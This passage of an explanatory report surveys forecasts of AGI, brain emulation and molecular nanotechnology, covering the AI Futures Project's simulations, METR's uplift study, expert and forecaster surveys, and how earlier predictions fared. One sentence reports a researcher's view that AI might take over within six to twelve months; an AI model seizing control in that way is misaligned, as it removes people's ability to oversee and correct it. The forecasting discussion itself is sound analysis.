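The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has turned this evidence into dates more explicitly than anyone else. Around the start of 2026 it published a simulation of how AI speeds up software engineers and researchers, and how their faster work improves AI. Several members run the simulation with their own estimates of the inputs.

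Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland began with a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid 2028 and mid 2030. METR had revised its chart, new models had kept to the faster trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

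By August the group had come to prefer another measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It has a clearer finish line than the time horizon does. In the simplest version, the uplift u minus 1 grows exponentially, and Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, 20 at the finish, and a doubling time of five months:

t = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

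This again gives a date in the first half of 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. In April, Anthropic's employees had put their own at 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from an experiment by METR, was 1.04, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

The forecasts moved again after METR's study of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably happen during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed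 down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The forecasters first used METR's findings to estimate how much AI was speeding up progress. If AI caused about 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it was making progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI sped them up gave mid 2028.

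Finally, they kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later, because most of the runs they had first kept showed a steeper rise between May and November.

The problem is that few runs qualified. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month, so someone who trusted the simulation should have doubted METR's number. If METR's findings were five times as likely with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a lower one, odds of 4 to 96 would become 20 to 96, a probability of about 17%.

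The forecasters had reason not to trust the simulation that far. They had regularly adjusted its results by hand to allow for its mistakes, and a surprising observation is evidence that the model is wrong as well as that the world is unusual. But the February 2027 median comes from the same model, so it is suspect too. They looked for the flaw but could not reach a strong conclusion. The other methods add little independent support, since most of them rely on data about Anthropic from the same year, and the forecasters named METR's study as their biggest single source.

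Not everyone was surprised by METR's study. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before it appeared, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He thinks people who changed their dates a lot had given too little weight to what the companies were saying.

Automating AI research is also a narrower goal than AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the study contains no evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts in virtually every field. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think it will require data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, and METR found nothing at Anthropic that bears on this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence that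 progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up without extra compute.

### Multiplying the necessary steps

Other forecasters ignore the curve and list everything that would have to happen. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders considered AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave a probability to each of ten requirements:

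| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such an AI | 60% |
| A way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% |

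The product is 0.4%. Few of the individual figures look extreme, and the list includes obstacles that don't show up in a chart of benchmark scores, such as an electricity shortage or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

Critics object that such steps are correlated. If five steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, all five succeed 8% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. But it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like after those successes. An AI that learned faster than people could help to design cheaper chips and better robots, so the later probabilities ought to be much higher than they seem today.

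Small errors of this kind also multiply. Halving the chance of failure at each of the ten steps would raise the product thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%.

A forecaster can also lower the overall probability by dividing the steps more finely, because people seldom give any step a probability near 100%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%, and Trump won the following year. Trump's win alone does not refute a 2% forecast, but several of the stages were clearly not independent, since a candidate who does well in early primaries gains money and supporters for the later ones.

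The method also leaves out other routes to the same result. Removing the requirement for robots, which AGI does not need, raises the product only to 0.7%, so the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is mostly about costs, learning and chips. The two methods can err in opposite directions on those questions. Extending a curve can hide a new obstacle, because the curve reflects only obstacles that people have already overcome. Listing obstacles can make overcoming each one look like a matter of chance, even if the field has overcome such obstacles at a steady rate for years.

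### The cost of a connectome

For whole-brain emulation, the best long-run series is the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections. The worm's 1986 wiring diagram cost about $16,000 per neuron. Mapping a small brain, such as a zebrafish larva's, now costs around $100 per neuron, and developers of new methods are aiming for about $1. A rough check on the fruit fly gives a figure of a similar order of magnitude to the current cost. Correcting its wiring diagram took 33 person-years, which comes to about $24 per neuron at an assumed $100,000 per person-year, before the cost of imaging.

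| Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At $1 per neuron, a mouse map would cost less than many scientific instruments, but a human map would need the budget of a large national programme. The price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron for the human map to cost $1 billion.

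The date depends heavily on which part of the record one extends. The cost per neuron fell from $16,000 to $100 in about forty years, which is 7.3 halvings, or one every five and a half years. At that rate, it would reach $1 in the early 2060s. If better software now halves it every two years, it would reach $1 around 2040. A cost per neuron measured in a small animal is also too low for a mouse. A cubic millimetre of mouse brain holds less than a sixth as many neurons as the same volume of larval zebrafish brain, so each one takes more tissue to image, and the mapped piece of mouse cortex has about twelve times as many synapses per neuron as the fly's brain.

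It is clear when a brain map is complete, but its completion date is not enough to predict when an emulation will follow. Anyone who dated the worm's emulation by its wiring diagram would have wrongly chosen 1986. The price of a useful map may even rise for a time if future maps include molecular labels.

Data on recordings of living brains would track the goal better. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The largest mouse recordings cover 1% to 2% of the brain, so recording all of it would take about six more doublings, or some forty years. But this estimate assumes that the trend will continue, which is doubtful because better cameras cannot stop living tissue from scattering light.

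### What a nanotechnology series would measure

Molecular nanotechnology has no series of comparable milestones from which to project a date. IBM's researchers arranged xenon atoms in 1990 and CBN Nano Technologies bonded carbon atoms in 2026, but these results don't form a trend, because sliding a loosely attached atom is a different operation from forming a chosen bond. The steady shrinking of transistors can't supply the missing trend either, because chipmakers pattern whole surfaces at once and could keep getting better at it without learning to carry out a single new reaction by mechanical positioning.

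The closest equivalent of a time horizon would be the longest sequence of bond-forming steps that a machine completes with every error found and repaired. Researchers could publish it each year, along with the share of failures they could not repair. They would also need to count the different reactions that work reliably, particularly on diamond.

Speed would be the easiest to plot. If one device now managed a placement per minute, reaching Drexler's million per second would take 26 doublings, or 26 years at one doubling a year and 52 years at one every two years. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic, or whether speed would improve smoothly. It might stay almost flat for as long as researchers need to inspect every placement, then jump once they no longer need to.

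Without such data, forecasters rely on impressions of how far the field has come. Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries, for example, depends on a guess at how much of the necessary progress engineers have made, and it assumes a constant pace. That assumption is strange for a field where one company did most of the relevant experiments in two years. That company's yields from 2025 and 2026 could become the first points of a real data series if it, or preferably another laboratory, repeats the same measurements as the structures get larger.

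## What experts and forecasters predict now

In the spring of 2026, a large panel of AI experts predicted AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century. Volunteers who follow AI closely have predicted it for the early 2030s. Neuroscientists predict the first emulation of a human brain around 2125. The predictions usually quoted for molecular nanotechnology come from a few individuals, and most were made more than ten years ago.

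### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI under LEAP's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical work and cost at most five times as much as human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it must also be commercially available and reach the 90% mark in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against human performance in 2025.

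Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

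A news report that shortened this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the other 20%. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

The same panelists predicted when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts put AGI about twenty years after that, which suggests that they don't expect software skills to carry over quickly to other jobs.

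Some of the answers were out of date before the survey closed. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May.

The survey also came before METR's November study of Anthropic. After that study, the AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. A collection like this can't show how opinion moved overall, because people who have changed their minds have more reason to publish than people who haven't.

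### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions by describing the survey in the invitation as about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying respondents about $50.

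The response rate was 15%. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents. A representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

The survey's main milestone was high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, so this is a higher standard than AGI as defined here. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

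AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers are now about two years old and predate most of the progress in AI agents.

### Volunteers and prediction platforms

People who forecast AI in their spare time give much earlier dates. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 such people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

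Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has a question on AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. But over the year before February 2026, both dates moved two years further into the future.

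| Who | When asked | What AI must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Volunteers (AI Digest) | Winter 2024–25 | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Pass four tests, including robotics | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Meet LEAP's two conditions | 2050, if before 2100 |
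| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Meet LEAP's two conditions | 2047, if before 2100 |

Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. The Metaculus test is stricter than LEAP's in one way, because it requires a capable robot, yet Metaculus users gave a much earlier date. But 80,000 Hours points out that the test is too easy in another way, since an AI could pass it without being able to work on long projects or have original scientific ideas.

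Groups using the same definition have also disagreed. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that an AI would meet the Metaculus definition by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so some of the difference may be due to new evidence rather than to who was asked.

### How wording changes the answer

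AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. It defines the full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent forecast for all tasks.

These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain a gap this large.

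80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because the question was whether machines could be built to do the job, not whether anyone would want them to.

Another pair of answers has the same problem. The median researcher gave a 30% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, but only a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by then. Doing every task includes doing that job, so the second probability ought to be at least as high as the first.

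Researchers asked for a number of years also gave earlier dates than those asked for a probability. In the 2023 median answers reported by Adamczewski, this was true for both occupations and tasks.

| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance after 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 10% chance after 40 years, 50% after 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

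For tasks, the estimated probability reached 50% after 20 years (2043) with one wording and after 40 years (2063) with the other. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

Adamczewski reanalysed the survey to produce one forecast from all these answers. The reanalysis combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and took the median answer instead of averaging the probabilities as the original analysis had. It gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The widely reported date of 2047 was based only on the question about tasks.

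The 2073 date is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right, and it may not be the correct reading of the survey. Adamczewski had very low confidence that taking the median was better than averaging. The reanalysis is more useful for showing how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than a single middle date.

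Averaging the years themselves would have been worse because a few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 784,000 years.

### The panel's scenarios for 2030

A forecast can also change meaning when someone reports it. In 2025 LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Experts were then reported to have given the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

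*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario described AI that was nearly or already AGI, which left respondents who expected less with no scenario to choose. An update on 14 November added the question's actual wording, which revealed a different problem. The survey had asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

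The answer is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "moderate" should answer 23% for "rapid", even though they are certain that most of the panel won't choose it.

The missing fourth scenario affects the 23% figure less, because anyone who expected progress slower than "slow" could still predict that most panelists would choose "slow" as the closest match. But the results can't distinguish people who expect something close to AGI by 2030 from people who expect very little change.

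### Neuroscientists on brain emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). Both response rates were lower than in AI Impacts' survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so probably few people took part because of their views on uploading.

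The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Respondents chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
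| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date of 2125 is less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a list of years. The nearest options were 2095 and 2150, so someone who thought 2111 most likely would also have chosen 2125. The last two options were 2200 and "Never".

The neuroscientists also considered an animal brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals before storing it at a very low temperature. Assuming the procedure had worked perfectly, the median respondent gave a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40% for whether someone could in theory use the brain to make an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-related behaviour. The emulation estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the electrical activity of the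 animal's brain cells.

These probabilities are hard to reconcile with the dates. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but gave only a 62% chance that a full structural map and detailed recordings would be enough to make one, even in theory. There may be other ways to make an emulation, and the questions weren't identical. But the AI researchers were also more optimistic when they had to name a year, so the format of the question may have made these dates too early.

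The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. One likely reason is that neuroscientists disagree about how memories are stored. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and their strengths, but they disagreed about how much detail someone would need to measure to read a memory.

Expertise made little difference to the estimates. The memory specialists gave a median probability of 30% for decoding memories, compared with 50% for the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could have been due to chance. People who rated themselves as more expert in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling did not give reliably different estimates. Some respondents who agreed that memories are stored in connections added comments such as "wild speculation".

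Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research into preserving people for possible revival, so the researchers were not neutral about the outcome. But they published the wording of their questions, and their main results include the many respondents who thought preservation would fail. MIT's McGovern Institute asked six of its own researchers about emulation and gives no date. It says many neuroscientists think that mapping all the brain's circuits and understanding what each one does are beyond current technology and computing power.

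### Forecasts for molecular nanotechnology

The dates usually quoted for molecular nanotechnology are each the judgement of one or two people. The main ones are Kurzweil's prediction of the 2020s, Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries, and Drexler and Phoenix's view that a well-funded programme might take a decade.

These forecasts are very thin evidence, and combining their dates would not improve it. Drexler and Phoenix did not predict when anyone would fund such a programme, so their ten-year estimate has no starting date. None of the forecasts comes with a probability, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. They also predate the mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026, the most relevant evidence so far.

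It isn't obvious whom a better survey should ask. Scientists who move atoms with microscopes understand the chemistry but have little reason to study the design of whole factories. Most people who have spent years designing nanofactories did so because they already believed in them. A survey could report the two groups separately and ask about specific products, such as a diamond part of 1,000 atoms made to an exact plan. If it asked only about "nanotechnology", some respondents would probably think of a few carbon atoms on silicon and others of a desktop factory.

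### What a median is worth

Asking thousands of people reduces errors that differ from person to person, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce errors that respondents share. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same new models, so they may all be surprised in the same direction. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

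Researchers' dates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the combined 50% date for some participants in the 2016 survey moved from 2062 to 2076 when they were surveyed again in 2019. Because dates can move by more than a decade within a few years, and by several decades when the question is worded differently, the difference between a median of 2047 and one of 2050 means very little.

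Under Bayes' rule, such a median is evidence for AGI in the 2040s only to the extent that researchers would have been more likely to answer 2047 if AGI were coming then than if it were coming in the 2030s or the 2070s. In 2023 they had little information that could distinguish these possibilities, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. AI Impacts itself considers the predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

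The surveys are better evidence about what informed people consider possible. They show that many AI researchers take human-level AI within a few decades seriously, but that researchers don't agree it is close. A quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 more than a 60% chance, which may matter more for planning than the median forecast.

The median can be especially misleading when opinion splits into two groups. Someone with no reason to favour either group of neuroscientists might reasonably put the odds of memory preservation at around 40%, but it would be wrong to conclude that most neuroscientists think the odds are close to even. An experiment showing where memories are stored could prove one group largely right and move the estimate far from 40%.

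Respondents' expertise may also be in the wrong subject. A researcher who publishes excellent papers on one kind of algorithm may know little about the electricity supply or robotics, and may have no practice at estimating probabilities. A neuroscientist who records from mouse neurons may know little about the future cost of electron microscopes. Superforecasters have practice at estimating probabilities but often lack the technical knowledge. The LEAP experts and superforecasters reached similar dates despite their different weaknesses. This is mildly reassuring, although both groups had seen much the same public evidence.

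People who expect a technology to arrive soon are more likely to work on it. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which people who had attended a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, while a group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050.

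*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Part of the difference in expectations about work may be due to the jobs themselves, since AI is better at writing software than at most other work.

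Anthropic's employees may be more optimistic because optimists apply to work there, or because they benefit if the company succeeds. They may also know more, since they can see unreleased models. The survey results don't show how much each explanation contributes, but comparing insiders' and outsiders' past accuracy could help.

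## How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early, as did most predictions that set a date for molecular nanotechnology or brain emulation. Since 2022, however, AI has usually reached test scores and revenue targets sooner than forecasters expected, though it has changed jobs and public opinion more slowly than some of them predicted.

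### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College wrote in their proposal that ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions, but those problems took decades. Armstrong and two colleagues later examined the proposal in *AI prediction case study 1*, the first of their studies of famous forecasts.

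In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Open Philanthropy (2016) calls this forecast optimistic but notes that it has no explicit date. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists two of his other forecasts, which did have deadlines. One was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took forty. The other was that by 1985 machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

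Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The two found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

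Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts explained in 2016 that the two authors had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, and both agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation.

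| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In these figures, AGI researchers' predictions are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. The data are sparse and show only what each group predicted, so we can't use them to decide which group to trust.

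### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the year 2009 in detail. It is one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh. Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited rated roughly as many wrong as right, which is still respectable for a ten-year forecast. When volunteers later scored the book's predictions for 2019, they judged more than half to be clearly wrong.

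The dates for some of his 2005 forecasts have also passed. Supercomputers reached 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, about a year later than he predicted. His price forecast was much less accurate. A $700 graphics card released in 2020 performed about 3 × 10^13 single-precision calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than 1% of the computing power he had predicted. Nobody had an effective model of a whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and nobody has yet built the nanobots that were supposed to scan one.

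Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI may still turn out right. AI Forecast Ledger rates the prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by then as on track. But his argument for the date looks weaker, because he expected models of the brain to help supply the software, and AI developers have mostly relied on training with text and automatic rewards instead.

### AI forecasts since 2022

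In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts were asked 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI also beat expectations on three benchmarks of mathematics and language understanding. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

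General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors, because the same people were far too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

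The 421 volunteers in AI Digest's survey did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but the survey's timing helped. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% while the survey was open, already more than the median forecast from people who had answered before its announcement. The volunteers underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

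In October 2026 Todd assessed how well several groups, including himself, had forecast the previous 18 months. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. Yet he expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of about three hours at the end of 2026, which AI reached in the spring. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

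| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Volunteers: 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | Volunteers: 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Volunteers: 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Volunteers: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Volunteers: 2% | 0.6% |
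| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The revenue result holds even though OpenAI's reported figure was later cut by $20 billion because it had counted sales through partners in full, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026). OpenAI's lower figure was about $50 billion, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion in September, so together they had still passed $90 billion early.

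Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress continued on the new one. He also misread low scores. On a trend that grows by a constant percentage, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

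### The 2054 forecast

The largest error Todd reports was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution is right, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

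Todd was also far off, having given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why forecasts like this are difficult. People are fairly good at estimating how long a job will take if it mainly needs money and hard work, which they called "grind". They are much worse when it needs an insight, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. AI researchers have done better on more ordinary milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones that researchers had been asked about six years earlier, and judged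 the forecasts "just right" overall.

If AGI mainly requires more computing power and training data, predicting its date resembles the kind of forecasting that people do reasonably well. If it needs one more new idea, the task is more like predicting when the Millennium problem would be solved. An expert who misjudges whether a new idea is needed could be wrong by decades in either direction.

### Forecasts that changed within months

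On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called this forecast much too conservative. A new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and it had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

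The correction may have gone too far. METR's November update put recent models at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is well above her January median but well below 100 hours. The comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from those she had in mind.

The record of *AI 2027* is also mixed. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, the year they thought most likely, though their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on software repairs in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

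In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also removed the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation, so the increase doesn't mean that progress sped up by the same amount. Their biggest error was about public concern over AI, which hadn't grown in the survey they chose to measure it. They found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario.

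Lifland and colleagues say that if METR's November study of Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later.

Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of the year. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. A date that can move by two years in eight months is a poor basis for a long-term plan, even though it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives.

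### AI predictions that came too early

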